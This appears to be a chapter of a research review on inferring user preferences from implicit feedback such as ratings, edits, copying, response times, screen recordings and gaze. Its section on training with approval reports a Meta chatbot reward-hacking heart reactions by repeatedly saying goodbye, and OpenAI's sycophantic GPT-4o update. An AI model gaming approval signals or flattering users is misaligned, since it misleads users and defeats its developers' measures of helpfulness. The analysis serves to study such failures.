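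Most users never rate anything. *Reading Between the Lines* (Nam, Salawa and Chandra, 2025) sampled 372 Google developers who used an internal coding assistant over nine weeks, and found thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings on 0.6% of turns and in 2% of conversations. Written feedback is slightly more common. *Feedback by Design* (Sharma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites a dataset of about a million ChatGPT conversations, roughly 4% of which contained written feedback, often as vague as "wrong". In the paper's interviews with 16 regular users, the obstacles to giving better feedback included difficulty verifying an answer and explaining what was wrong with it. Paid raters judge whatever the company gives them, though often under close monitoring.

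The users who do respond are unlikely to be typical. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (2025) found positive feedback in only 1.25% of user messages, because satisfied users often end the conversation. Suppose users like 80% of a chatbot's answers, but rate only 0.5% of the answers they like and 2% of those they dislike. Out of 100,000 answers, 400 get a thumbs-up and 400 a thumbs-down. The chatbot would appear to please users only half the time, and collecting more ratings would not correct the error.

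### Training on approval

Meta's experience shows how a system can learn to win approval without becoming more useful. Users of its chatbot can press on an answer to give it a heart, called a Love reaction, and do so for about one message in a thousand. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model on a million examples to predict these hearts. A heart is a rating, because the user deliberately judges a particular answer, although the researchers call it an implicit signal. They then trained chatbots on a mixture of the predicted hearts and separate scores for helpfulness and safety, and compared them in an A/B test, which gives users different versions at random.

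| Weight on hearts | Change in hearts received | Change in helpfulness score | Answers containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (baseline) | (baseline) | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

Because hearts are rare, the 28% increase amounts to 28 more hearts per 100,000 answers. The biggest gains came in role-play, relationship support and companionship, and the trained chatbots became noticeably more bubbly.

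The chatbot with the heaviest weight on hearts sometimes said goodbye turn after turn. This is an example of reward hacking, in which a system raises its score without doing what the score was meant to measure. Users often give a heart at the end of a pleasant conversation, so messages containing "bye" had been twice as likely as the average message to get one. Both trained versions also asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline. The reward model was poor at distinguishing true answers from false ones and sometimes marked down justified refusals.

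The reward model, however, predicted hearts very accurately. Across ten versions of the chatbot, the model's average score had a correlation of 0.95 with the change in hearts from real users. These predictions gave Meta much less information about whether the chatbot had helped people.

OpenAI released its sycophantic GPT-4o update in a similar way. OpenAI says that its automated evaluations looked good and that users in A/B tests seemed to like the new version, but some expert testers had said the model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI had no evaluation for sycophancy at the time, so it had to weigh the testers' unease against the users' approval, and it decided to launch. It later called this the wrong decision and said it would let such qualitative concerns block future launches.

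OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company's first statement, attributed the problem to focusing too much on short-term feedback and neglecting how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. A user may enjoy a flattering answer but later tire of the flattery or make a bad decision because of it, and a thumbs-up on that answer can't reflect either outcome. OpenAI was already collecting implicit feedback, since its A/B tests tracked usage patterns as well as ratings, but this did not prevent the mistake. The evidence that did indicate a problem came from people who had spent time with the model and said what they thought of it.

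In votes from LMArena, a public site where visitors choose between answers from two chatbots, Movva and colleagues found that refusing a request cut an answer's chance of winning by 31 percentage points, the largest effect in that dataset. The examples they checked were mostly proper refusals of toxic requests, and the winning answer was often unsafe. In HH-RLHF, a dataset that Anthropic collected to train helpful and harmless assistants, going along with violent or illegal requests lowered an answer's chance of winning by 14 percentage points. Developers commonly pool the two datasets, so they train models on contradictory preferences about harmful requests.

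Movva and colleagues reversed the votes in up to 1,000 of the LMArena pairs where the refusal had lost most clearly. A reward model trained on the original votes scored 9% on a safety test where guessing gets 25%. One trained on the reversed votes scored 46%, with no measurable loss elsewhere. The visitors had presumably voted for what they wanted, so measuring their wishes more faithfully would only have confirmed the original votes. Reversing the votes relies on a judgment that some wishes should not count, for the sake of people who never visited the site.

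### Where more intimate data might help

A camera would not have prevented the problems with Meta's chatbot or GPT-4o. People probably smile at warm farewells and flattery, so a system trained on their facial expressions could have learned to produce both faster. The student's pulse also cannot show that she wants her chatbot to refuse her next month.

Unrated conversations are a more promising case, because everyone who uses a chatbot leaves some trace of what they did with its answers. That includes the 98% of conversations in which Google's developers gave no thumbs-up or thumbs-down. The economic games are another, because participants' earlier choices predicted their later ones better than a two-hour interview did. But the participants made those earlier choices knowingly, in a study they had agreed to join.

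## Clicks, edits and engagement as evidence of preference

In 1938 the economist Paul Samuelson proposed a theory of consumers that relied only on what they buy. Economists had explained purchases by utility, a quantity of satisfaction that nobody could observe. Samuelson replaced it with a test of consistency. If a shopper buys four coffees and a bagel when one coffee and four bagels would have cost the same, her purchase reveals that she prefers the first basket to the second. If she is consistent, she won't buy the second basket on a day when she could afford the first, and an economist can check this from her receipts.

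From the 1970s onwards, Amartya Sen objected that choices reflect more than preferences. The shopper may buy coffee out of habit or duty, or because she doesn't know that the shop sells tea. In one of Sen's examples, a dinner guest politely leaves the last apple in the basket, but takes an apple when there are two. By Samuelson's test, she preferred nothing to an apple in the first case and an apple to nothing in the second. She wanted an apple both times, but an observer can work this out only by knowing that it is polite to leave the last one.

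### The case for behaviour

One of the three main arguments for behavioural evidence is that choices have consequences for the person making them. Someone can overstate in a survey what they would pay for a product without losing anything, but buying it takes money. Similarly, Misra, Pacchiano and colleagues (2026), in *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits*, expect edits to be of reasonable quality because the user needs the finished text, whereas a paid rater has no use for the answers being compared.

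Behavioural data is also plentiful, since even the many chatbot users who never rate anything produce it. Users don't have to understand their own preferences for their behaviour to reveal them. The language learner in the last section never mentioned disliking proverbs, but the dislike was evident from their choices.

In his book on AI safety, *Human Compatible* (2019), the computer scientist Stuart Russell argues that machines should be uncertain about what people want and should treat human behaviour as the ultimate source of information about it. He counts written records of what people have done as behaviour too. He doesn't assume that people choose well. When the Go champion Lee Sedol played losing moves against the program AlphaGo, it would have been wrong to infer that he wanted to lose. On Russell's view, a machine has to learn how people fall short of their aims as well as what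 the aims are. This makes the inference much harder, because the same losing move could be a good player's mistake or a deliberate attempt to lose.

### Two selves and one feed

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, model one way in which people fall short. They compare an online platform to a party host who sees a guest finish a bowl of potato chips and refills it, when the guest may have been hoping that the host would take it away. In their model, each user has an impulsive self, which reacts only to the item on the screen, and a reflective self, which looks ahead. A visit goes as follows:

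1. The reflective self decides whether to open the platform at all, by weighing the whole visit against other uses of the time.
2. The user looks at one item after another. While the reflective self is interested, each item is worth $v$ to it on average. Each item also costs $W$, the value of whatever else the user could be doing.
3. After each item, the reflective self wants to continue with probability $q$. Once it has had enough, further items are worth nothing to it.
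4. With probability $p$, an item hooks the impulsive self, and the user moves on to the next one automatically. Otherwise the reflective self decides, and it leaves if it has had enough.

Kleinberg and colleagues call $p$ the content's "moreishness". On average, the reflective self wants 1/(1 − q) items, and the impulsive self then adds p/(1 − p) more. The expected session length $T$ and the expected welfare $S$ of the reflective self are therefore

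$$T = \frac{1}{1-q} + \frac{p}{1-p} \qquad\qquad S = \frac{v-W}{1-q} - \frac{pW}{1-p}$$

If $S$ would be negative, the user stays away and both are zero. For example, let $W$ = 1, $v$ = 2 and $q$ = 0.9, and suppose the platform makes its content steadily more moreish:

| Moreishness (p) | Items viewed per visit | User's welfare |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 11 | 9 |
| 0.8 | 14 | 6 |
| 0.9 | 19 | 1 |
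| 0.95 | 0 (the user quits) | 0 |

A platform that tracks only session length records steady improvement as moreishness rises to 0.9. At 0.95, a visit would be worth −9 to the user, so the user stops coming.

The platform could also have reached 14 items per visit by making its content interesting for longer. With no moreishness and $q$ raised to about 0.93, the user views 14 items and her welfare is 14 instead of 6. The two sessions have the same average length, so the platform can't tell from average length which change it has made. Whether she comes back is better evidence, because in this model her reflective self makes that decision, but it takes longer to collect. At a moreishness of 0.9 she still comes back, even though the visit is barely worth her time.

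Longer sessions can also be worse for users when nothing is moreish. A repair tutorial split into twenty short videos may keep someone watching longer than one good video would, while giving them less per minute. If $v$ falls to 1.2 and $q$ rises to 0.95, the session doubles to 20 items and welfare falls from 10 to 4. Similarly, a chatbot that needs five replies to settle a simple question will have longer conversations than one that needs only one.

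Kleinberg and colleagues prove that maximising engagement comes close to maximising welfare if none of the available content is very moreish and all of it is about equally valuable. Welfare can also rise with engagement at first, then fall as engagement keeps rising. Suppose an item's enjoyment $v$ increases with its moreishness $p$, with $v = 2 + p$. Welfare then rises until $p$ reaches about 0.68 and falls to zero at about 0.95, while sessions keep getting longer.

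The platform in this model has only one goal, to make its users happy. It harms them because it misreads their behaviour, so a developer's good intentions wouldn't solve the problem. The model assumes that the reflective self's preferences are the real ones, which no one could confirm from a log of behaviour. We also can't use the model to estimate how often real people scroll against their own wishes.

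### Engagement compared with what users say they want

In *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) examined this on Twitter (now X) in February 2023. Twitter ranked tweets by predicting how users would engage with them, for instance by replying, retweeting or lingering. For 806 users, a browser extension collected the first ten tweets the algorithm would have shown them and the ten most recent tweets from accounts they followed. Each user then answered questions about both sets, in shuffled order, including whether they wanted to see tweets like each one.

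Overall, users rated the algorithm's selection slightly higher than the chronological feed (by 0.06 standard deviations), but they rated its political tweets lower (by 0.18). Those tweets were also much angrier (by 0.75), and the algorithm's selection left users feeling worse about their political opponents. In Twitter's own experiments, people had spent more time on the site with the ranked feed.

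The result for political tweets is what we would expect if people engage with some content that they don't want more of. However, the overall result favours the algorithm, and people may not like to admit in a survey that they enjoy political fights. The study also covered only one moment in time, and its participants were younger and more Democratic than Twitter users generally.

Following users' stated wishes had the drawback of removing tweets from the other political side. Milli and colleagues re-ranked each person's roughly 20 tweets by that person's survey answers. The new top ten contained less anger and less partisan hostility, but mainly because of this removal. Hostility towards the other side stayed about the same.

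Some kinds of engagement match people's values better than others. Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026), in *Value misalignment in X’s feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, studied 715 US users of X. They used a language model to label the values that posts expressed, such as tradition or caring, and compared these with the values that each user claimed to hold. On a scale from −1 to 1, the accounts people followed matched their own values at 0.30, but the values that the algorithm promoted matched at −0.15. The match also varied with what users did:

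| Action | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| Reposting | 0.41 | 0.28 |
| Liking | 0.25 | 0.22 |
| Replying | −0.07 | 0.06 |

People often reply to a post to argue with it. In code that Twitter published in 2023, its algorithm could give a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like. Epstein and colleagues suggest that when users argue with posts they dislike, the algorithm shows them more such posts, but the researchers haven't tested whether the arguing is the cause. Their data on users' own actions cover only 961 actions by 149 people, and few were replies. In a replication, the algorithm's match with Republicans' values was slightly positive, while its match with Democrats' values remained negative.

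Liking and reposting are close to ratings, since people mostly use them to show approval. So the behaviour that best matched users' values was also the behaviour they most clearly meant as a message.

In *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation*, Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia (2026) studied such gaps among people aged 18 to 24. Participants had one minute to scroll through a mock feed of eight posts and engage as they normally would. They then divided ten coins among eight other posts of the same types, according to how much they wanted similar content in their ideal feed. They gave significantly more coins to posts from reliable sources, but they had not engaged with those sources any more than with unreliable ones. One participant recalled liking a single conspiracy post and then being shown many more.

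This study can't show how common the gap is, because the researchers excluded people without one and studied only 20 people. Their criterion for a gap was also easy to meet. Participants qualified if they engaged with a type of low-quality post and later gave it no more than one coin, but an even split would have given each post only 1.25 coins. The participants' explanations are more useful, such as that engaging with a post doesn't mean wanting more like it.

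### Learning from edits

Chatbot users rewrite drafts, and their edits are unusually informative because they show what the user wanted instead. *Aligning LLM Agents by Learning Latent Preference from User Edits* (Gao, Taymanov and colleagues, 2024) introduced CIPHER, an early system that turns edits into written descriptions of the user's preferences.

Suppose the student asks for a summary of an encyclopedia article and rewrites the result as bullet points. CIPHER uses a language model to compare the two versions and write a phrase that would explain the change, such as "brief, with bullet points". It stores the phrase along with a numerical representation of the task. When she asks for another summary, CIPHER finds the most similar past tasks, merges their phrases and adds the result to the prompt. The chatbot isn't retrained, and she can read and correct what the system has inferred about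 her.

CIPHER tries to avoid treating a preference for one situation as a preference for all of them. The student may want bullet points for her notes and a chatty tone for emails to friends. In Gao and colleagues' tests, systems that learned one description for everything wrote summaries that needed more editing than those of a chatbot that learned nothing. Over 200 tasks, CIPHER reduced editing by 31% for summaries and 73% for emails, compared with no learning. A chatbot told the correct preference each time would have reduced it by 86% and 94%.

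GPT-4 made the edits in these experiments, following preferences that the researchers had written. The results therefore show that CIPHER can partly recover a preference when that preference drives the edits. Sen's objection applies to real users. The student may make an email more formal because her professor expects it, although she dislikes formal emails. CIPHER also treats a nearly unedited draft as confirmation of its guess, even if she sent it without reading it. Human judges preferred CIPHER's summaries to those from the best competing method in 73% of 15 comparisons.

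Misra and colleagues describe three ways to train the model itself on an edit. A developer can use the edited text as an example to imitate, treat it as the winner of a comparison with the original draft, or use the amount of editing as a penalty. Imitation works badly if the user fixed only the worst sentence and left the rest mediocre. The comparison is still valid then, because it assumes only that the edit improved the draft. Misra and colleagues trained models in these ways and let the system gradually favour whichever led to the least editing. This did better than relying on one kind of training, though again with simulated users.

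### Learning from complaints

Users who don't edit an answer may complain about it. *DRIFT* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025), which is unrelated to the Drift method in the previous section, used conversations from a public collection in which GPT-4 had labelled users as dissatisfied in 12% of cases and satisfied in only 5%. Because praise is so rare, DRIFT doesn't use it in its main training. It treats the answer the user complained about as rejected and a new answer from the current model as chosen, trains on the pair with DPO, and then repeats the process with the improved model.

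With about 11,000 complaints, a small model's score on WildBench, a test built from real users' requests, rose from 48.7 to 51.7. Its win rate on AlpacaEval, where a language model compares answers, rose from 37.7% to 46.6%. Adjusting for the judge's tendency to favour longer answers reduced this second gain to three percentage points.

It is also unclear how much of the improvement came from users. Wang, Li and colleagues got similar gains when they applied the method to a dataset in which GPT-4, rather than real users, had scored the answers. Hiding the complaint from the model while it wrote the new answer also made little difference. Much of the benefit may therefore come from training the model to favor its own fresh answers over a fixed set of weaker ones. The method does not check whether the new answer would have satisfied the person who complained.

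Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, argue that complaints are more useful than such tests suggest. They were responding partly to Liu and colleagues, who had found mixed results from using the content of users' follow-ups. Don-Yehiya and colleagues had models revise the answers that had drawn 1,000 real complaints, with and without seeing the complaint.

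| | Problem fixed without the complaint | Problem fixed with it |
|---|---|---|
| Larger model | 70% | 89% |
| Smaller model | 26% | 53% |

When only the revision that used the complaint had fixed the problem, an AI judge that didn't see the complaint preferred that revision 34% of the time for the larger model and 54% for the smaller one. Developers who evaluate their training with such a judge may conclude that feedback is useless when it has worked.

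The finding is weaker for real conversations than it looks, because another AI judge decided whether each problem had been fixed, and it agreed with a human checker only slightly better than chance. When the researchers planted errors in good answers, the agreement was high and complaints still helped. The smaller model fixed 78% of the errors with complaints and 43% without. Complaints evidently give a model information it wouldn't have worked out alone. But in real conversations, the researchers' filter classified only about half of them as relevant to other users. If someone asks for a pasta recipe and then says it should be vegan, the complaint is about their own dinner, and a developer would be wrong to train a model to apply it to everyone.

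### Learning from copying

Copying an answer takes one click and reveals very little by itself. The simplest way to turn copies into labels is to count copied answers as good and all others as bad, but this can label good answers as bad. Satisfied users may have no reason to copy, and some kinds of answer, such as a kind reply about a breakup, are rarely copied however good they are, while code often is.

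Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment*, propose a correction called ImplicitRM. It assumes that a copy happens only if the user likes the answer and is also inclined to copy that sort of answer. Let $y$ be the estimated probability of the first and $t$ of the second. If the user doesn't copy, the probability that they liked the answer anyway is

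$$\frac{y(1-t)}{1-yt}$$

Suppose the reward model initially assigns an 80% probability that the user likes an answer. If the answer is code, which satisfied users copy 90% of the time, and the user doesn't copy it, the probability drops to 29%. If the answer is a reply about a breakup, which satisfied users copy only 5% of the time, not copying it lowers the probability only to 79%. ImplicitRM uses these probabilities as partial labels, updates its estimates of $y$ and $t$, and repeats.

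Wang, Yang and colleagues tested it on three datasets of explicit ratings, from which they generated artificial copying behaviour. They measured how much of the variation in the true ratings each reward model explained:

| Dataset | Uncopied answers counted as bad | Best competing method | ImplicitRM |
|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer | 12% | 28% | 31% |
| UltraFeedback | 15% | 48% | 52% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 55% | 75% | 79% |

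A chatbot trained with the corrected reward model also scored higher on safety tests, reaching 0.93 instead of 0.84 on one of them.

The paper's title describes its reward modelling as unbiased, but the proof requires the estimated probabilities to be correct, and copying data alone can't guarantee that. If users copy 8% of a certain kind of answer, they might like 80% of those answers and copy a tenth of the ones they like, or they might like only 10% and copy 80% of those. Both explanations fit the log equally well, since it records only the product of $y$ and $t$. The estimates could be checked in the experiments because the true ratings were available. A company with only a log of copies would have to ask some users what they thought, or record more of what they did after reading the answer.

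## Response times and recordings of everyday computer use

A company that logs which answers users copy could also log how long each user took to decide. This is about the smallest possible amount of passive monitoring, since it records only one number per decision. At the other extreme, software can record everything on a person's screen for months. Mouse movements fall somewhere in between, and a later section describes an experiment, IFLLM, that recorded them together with gaze. The keystrokes and screenshots Meta collected from its employees are closer to full screen recording.

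### How response times reveal the strength of a preference

Suppose the student picks a short draft over a long one in half a second, then spends ten seconds choosing between two greetings. A log of clicks alone would show which options she chose, but not how strongly she preferred them. People tend to decide faster when they strongly prefer one option, so the times suggest that she cares more about length than about the greeting.

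Psychologists explain this with the drift-diffusion model. A person comparing options A and B gathers evidence, starting from zero. The evidence drifts towards A at an average rate $u$, which is how much more A is worth to the person than B, with random noise on top. The person picks A when the evidence reaches a barrier at $a$, and B when it reaches $-a$. Cautious people have higher barriers, so they decide more slowly and more consistently. The model gives

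$$P(A \text{ over } B) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-2au}} \qquad\qquad \text{mean time} = \frac{a\tanh(au)}{u}$$

The formula for choices is again the Bradley–Terry model, with a score difference of $2au$, so a developer who ignores response times is using the standard method.

To recover $u$ from the data, code a choice of A as +1 and a choice of B as −1. The noise averages out to zero, so the evidence at the moment of decision is, on average, $u$ multiplied by the mean time. But the evidence at that moment is always $a$ or $-a$, which is $a$ multiplied by the coded choice. The two averages must be equal, so

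$$\frac{\text{mean choice}}{\text{mean time}} = \frac{u}{a}$$

With $a$ = 1, the model predicts:

| Strength of preference (u) | Chance of picking A | Mean time | Untimed choices worth one timed choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 1.00 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 73.1% | 0.92 | 1.2 |
| 1 | 88.1% | 0.76 | 1.8 |
| 2 | 98.2% | 0.48 | 6.8 |
| 3 | 99.8% | 0.33 | 34 |

At $u$ = 2 the mean choice is 0.982 − 0.018 = 0.964, and dividing by the mean time of 0.482 gives 2. Someone with $u$ = 3 makes almost the same choices, so the two people would be hard to tell apart from a log of clicks, but the mean time at $u$ = 3 is nearly a third shorter. The last column follows from variance formulas derived in *Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) for estimating $u$ from many repeated choices. Timing adds a great deal of information about $u$ when the preference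 is strong, but none when the person is indifferent.

They then tested whether response times help a system find a person's favourite option within a time limit. The system decides which pairs to ask about as it goes along, which makes this a "bandit" problem. They fitted a drift-diffusion model to each participant in three datasets of timed choices, including choices between snacks, and used the fitted models to simulate answers to the system's questions. In all three datasets, the system picked the wrong favourite less often when it used response times. When using them, it also did better than a system that ignored times and concentrated on close calls, which take longer to answer.

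These simulated people followed the drift-diffusion model by construction, so the experiments can't show how the method would cope with people who don't. The method also assumes that an option's worth is a weighted sum of its features, and that the time a person spends taking in the question is constant and known. (Leaving that time in the data made little difference in these tests.)

Sawarni, Sarmasarkar and Syrgkanis (2025), in *Preference Learning with Response Time*, extended the idea to large datasets where the developer doesn't pick the questions strategically, as is usual for chatbots. They proved that, when rewards are weighted sums of features, the error grows exponentially with the size of the rewards if only choices are used, but polynomially if response times are used too. Their method has to estimate how long each comparison should take, but they designed it so that small errors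 in this estimate have little effect on the learned rewards. They tested it on a public dataset of AI-generated images, using an existing scoring model in place of the user and simulating the choices and times. It learned the scores more accurately than a method that used only choices. The method assumes that everyone shares the same reward function.

*A General Framework for Estimating Preferences Using Response Time Data* (Echenique, Fallah and Jordan, 2025) provides some evidence from real people, using an experiment in which participants chose between payments at different dates. The researchers fitted a model to response times and choices from 100 of each person's decisions. It predicted 40 other choices with an average error rate of 6%, lower than that of a model fitted to choices alone. Adding response times also led the researchers to conclude that participants put more weight on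 later payments than the choices alone had suggested.

Response times vary for many reasons besides preference, such as how fast someone reads. *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) reduces this problem by comparing times only within groups of similar choices, such as those by the same rater, and using only the order of the times. If a rater takes 1.2 seconds to choose between one pair of answers and 2.3 seconds for another, the reward model learns to score the first pair further apart. In tests with simulated times, the method matched the accuracy of ordinary training while using 61–83% of the data. But when Kaufmann and colleagues tried it on a language model, they measured the strength of preferences by agreement between raters instead of response time.

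None of these four studies timed real people choosing between chatbot answers, which would be a harder test. When the student compares two long essays, she probably spends most of her time reading them, and an extra ten seconds might mean only that a friend texted her.

### Inferring traits from Facebook likes

Recording more of what people do can reveal facts about them that are unrelated to the choice they are making. In an early demonstration, described in *Ability Tests Measure Personality, Personality Tests Measure Ability*, Kosinski, Stillwell and Graepel tabulated which of 55,000 things each Facebook user had liked, compressed each user's row into 100 numbers, and used those numbers to predict the user's characteristics. *Toward Psychoinformatics* reports that the study covered more than 58,000 users and could predict sexuality, ethnicity or political attitudes in over 80% of cases.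 Personality was harder to predict, and the predictions had correlations of 0.29 to 0.43 with a questionnaire. A correlation of 0.4 means the two share only 16% of their variance.

In 2015 Youyou, Kosinski and Stillwell reported that predictions from likes matched people's own descriptions of their personality better than their friends' judgments did, with correlations of 0.56 for likes and 0.49 for friends. *Cross-platform and cross-interaction study of user personality based on images* later found that the pictures people posted on Twitter and Flickr were the most informative, followed by pictures they liked and then profile pictures, and that combining several kinds could improve predictions further.

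*Authentic self-expression on social media is associated with greater subjective well-being* reused the 2015 predictions for about 9,300 people. It treated a close match between someone's predicted personality and their own description as a sign of authentic self-expression online. A mismatch is hard to interpret because the prediction may be wrong, the person may be mistaken about themselves, or they may be putting on an act. Collecting more likes wouldn't show which of these is true.

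These traits are also an indirect way for a developer to learn preferences. A like already shows what someone approved of, and the researchers used it to infer something more private. Knowing roughly how extraverted the student is probably wouldn't help much in choosing between two drafts, since people's general self-descriptions poorly predicted their choices between chatbot answers.

### Turning screenshots into statements about a person

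The screenshot assistant from Shaikh and colleagues draws much broader inferences. It relies on what they call a general user model, a collection of written statements about one person, which the software builds as follows:

1. When the user types or clicks, the software takes a screenshot, and a vision model writes down what is on the screen and what the user did.
2. The privacy filter described earlier removes some of this.
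3. A language model writes statements that would explain the remaining observations. It gives each one a confidence from 1 to 10 and a score for how quickly it will go out of date.
4. The software finds related statements from earlier and revises them to fit the new evidence.

For example, if a user looks at ice cream recipes while writing, the software might record the statement "User periodically views ice cream recipes while writing" with a confidence of 6. If the user then sends a colleague a recipe during a meeting, the software revises the statement to one that recipes regularly distract the user and raises its confidence to 10.

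In the email test described earlier, participants rated 76% of the statements accurate, including all of those with a confidence of 10. Five people who let the software observe their screens rated 79% accurate. However, statements can be accurate just because they are obvious. A simpler version that considered each email separately and never revised its statements scored 74%, not significantly different from the full version, but participants preferred the full version's statements in a direct comparison.

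Some statements described preferences, such as one participant's annoyance at notifications from Academia.edu. Others were facts about someone's job or research. A few were judgments that people might not have shared with a colleague, such as that a participant was unhappy with their job. That participant marked the statement as correct. One person found a statement about their stress validating, while another found such statements judgmental.

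Besides using the filter, Shaikh and colleagues ran open models on servers that only their team could access, and they recommend that people run the software on their own machines. Users can edit or delete statements. Even so, participants flagged 7 of 180 statements based on their email as privacy violations. One participant, who was surprised to see friends' names, flagged two. Another, whose model had wrongly treated a phishing email as evidence of their interests, flagged three. A stranger could therefore alter someone's profile by sending them an email.

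In the screen study, the filter also kept sensitive topics because a participant had viewed and discussed them with others. Another participant worried about the recording at first but stopped caring after a day, and two of the five sometimes forgot it was running. They had agreed to the recording, but they weren't always aware of it when deciding what to do on their computers.

### Predicting what a person will do next

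For their study of a month of phone use, Shaikh and colleagues trained a model called LongNAP to predict people's next actions. It takes the last 16 actions, searches its notes on the person's past, and predicts the next eight actions. Another language model scores the prediction from 0 to 1 by comparing it with what the person did.

LongNAP was trained separately on two weeks of phone use from each of 20 people, then tested on each person's fourth week. Its average score was 0.38. Gemini 3.0 Flash, a general-purpose model with no such training, averaged 0.26 when it saw only recent actions and 0.27 when it also saw examples from the person's past. About 17% of LongNAP's predictions were mostly right, and this rose to 26% for the tenth of predictions it was most confident in. One of the easiest people to predict used their phone almost only to fill in online surveys.

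These are habits, and people don't endorse all of their habits. Shaikh and colleagues point out that a habitual procrastinator may not want a model that helps them procrastinate. This is a practical problem because they also released a simple assistant that carries out the actions LongNAP predicts. If the student usually opens YouTube when she gets stuck on an essay, such an assistant could predict this and open it for her. Its predictive fidelity would be high, but on reflection she might have preferred help with the essay.

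### Does a broader record reveal preferences?

In *Deep Personalization*, Shao, Bian and colleagues (2026) tried to learn when a person wants an assistant to offer help, which is a preference rather than a habit. Their desktop assistant, Coco, monitors the screen and decides whether to interrupt. It counts an accepted offer as a success and a rejected one as a mistake. It also looks back for missed opportunities, such as times when the user got stuck or asked an AI for help. Then it revises its own instructions.

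Ten people used Coco for a week. Its F1 score, which combines the share of its offers that people welcomed with the share of wanted help that it offered, rose from 0.20 to 0.52. On the first day, six of the ten received no helpful suggestions. One researcher also examined the rules Coco had learned on their own computer. By the second day, it had learned to offer help when the word "TODO" appeared. By the seventh, it had learned that the user welcomed help filling a gap in a document but preferred to insert checked material themselves.

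That is a real preference that few people would think to put in a settings menu. But the study had no comparison group, so we can't tell how much of the improvement came from recording the screen and how much from people's reactions to the offers.

Shao and colleagues provide some evidence on this from simulated users, whose wishes another AI model generated from four written personas. They tested three models with two ways of learning from feedback, and Coco's accumulated history improved the F1 score in all six combinations. But when the researchers removed the history and left only the current screen, Coco still kept between 68% and 92% of its gain over the unadapted model in five combinations, and 37% in the sixth. In the combination with the highest F1 score, Coco offered help in 25% of the moments when the user needed none, up from 5%.

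If real users are similar, most of the evidence about what people want comes from their reactions, and a long recording mostly adds context. That context can still be very useful. One participant in the earlier screenshot study was delighted with a moving plan that accounted for their budget, moving date and roommate. The software had gathered these details partly from the participant's conversation with the roommate, who had not joined the study.

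A response timer reveals little besides the strength of a preference, though it might hint at a person's caution, tiredness or reading speed. A screen recorder captures nearly everything the student does on her laptop, including what her friends write to her. Shao and colleagues kept these recordings on participants' own computers and collected only counts of ratings, dismissals and requests for help. This protects the student from the company, but her laptop would still hold a detailed profile of her that anyone with access to the laptop might read.

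The timer also has the advantage of measuring a choice between known options. With a screen recording, the developer has to guess what the person was deciding. If the student spends ten minutes on an essay-writing service's website, she may be tempted to buy an essay, or may be researching an article about cheating.

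## Gaze, facial expressions and brain activity

Sensors aimed at the student's eyes, face or scalp might show whether the essay-writing site tempted her, since they record her reactions while she looks at something the developer can identify. Researchers have tried all three. To turn a recording into a score, they first needed examples with known answers, and the source of those answers matters a great deal.

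### Gaze

An eye tracker uses a camera, usually with infrared light, to work out where on a screen a person is looking. Readers' eyes rest on a word for a fraction of a second and then jump to another, so the tracker can measure how long someone looked at each word.

*Seeing Eye to AI* (Lopez-Cardona, Segura et al., 2024; ICLR 2025) introduced GazeReward, a method that gives a reward model reading times along with the text it is scoring. With the best of several settings, one reward model's accuracy at predicting people's choices between answers rose from 65.5% to 71.5% on one dataset and from 53.3% to 62.4% on another.

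But nobody tracked the eyes of the people who made those choices. A separate model, trained on recordings of people reading other texts, predicted how long a typical reader would spend on each word. Its predictions depend only on the text, so they can't reflect what a particular rater noticed or disliked. They may still help the reward model by indicating which words tend to hold readers' attention, and if so, developers can get that benefit without watching their users. Lopez-Cardona and colleagues tested only reward models, so we don't know whether the method would produce a better chatbot.

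Readers also take in some of the text around the word they are looking at, mostly to its right. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Leveraging Psychophysical Attentional Distribution for Gaze-Augmented Reward Modeling*, spread each predicted reading time over the neighbouring words, which raised accuracy from 69.2% to 74.8% on the first of those datasets. Spreading it equally in both directions raised accuracy almost as much (to 74.2%), so the resemblance to human vision probably isn't the main reason for the improvement. Their largest gain, from 65.7% to 74.2%, came on UltraFeedback, a dataset in which an AI model, rather than human readers, had rated the answers.

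Papadopoulos, Navaneethan and colleagues (2026), in *Gaze Patterns Predict Preference and Confidence in Pairwise AI Image Evaluation*, recorded real gaze from 30 people as each made 60 choices between two AI-generated images. In the last second before a choice, their gaze shifted towards the image they were about to pick, and they were looking at it in about 80% of cases when they pressed the key. The last image someone looked at predicted the choice with 76% accuracy, but this is of little use to a developer, who learns the choice a moment later. The other gaze measures alone predicted 68% of choices. People spent only slightly longer looking at the image they chose (2.30 seconds, against 2.13 for the other).

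Gaze could be more useful for judging how sure people were. The number of times they looked back and forth between the images distinguished high-confidence choices from the rest with 66% accuracy, compared with 58% for response time and 55% for always guessing the more common answer. However, Papadopoulos and colleagues took the correct answers from the participants themselves, who reported their confidence by pressing one key after each choice, so a developer could ask raters how sure they are instead of tracking their gaze.

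### Facial expressions

The best-known attempt to learn from faces is *The EMPATHIC Framework for Task Learning from Implicit Human Feedback* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2020). Seventeen people watched a simulated taxi drive around a grid. The taxi gained 6 points for picking up a passenger, lost 1 for hitting a roadblock and lost 5 for hitting a parked car. The researchers knew what each viewer was hoping for because they paid viewers in proportion to the taxi's points. They told viewers only that their reactions were being recorded for research.

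Software extracted facial muscle and head movements from the videos, and a neural network learned to use these movements to estimate which kind of event the viewer was reacting to. The system could then work without knowing the points. It started with every possible ranking of the three objects, raised the probability of the rankings that best fitted a new viewer's reactions, and drove the taxi according to the most likely ranking.

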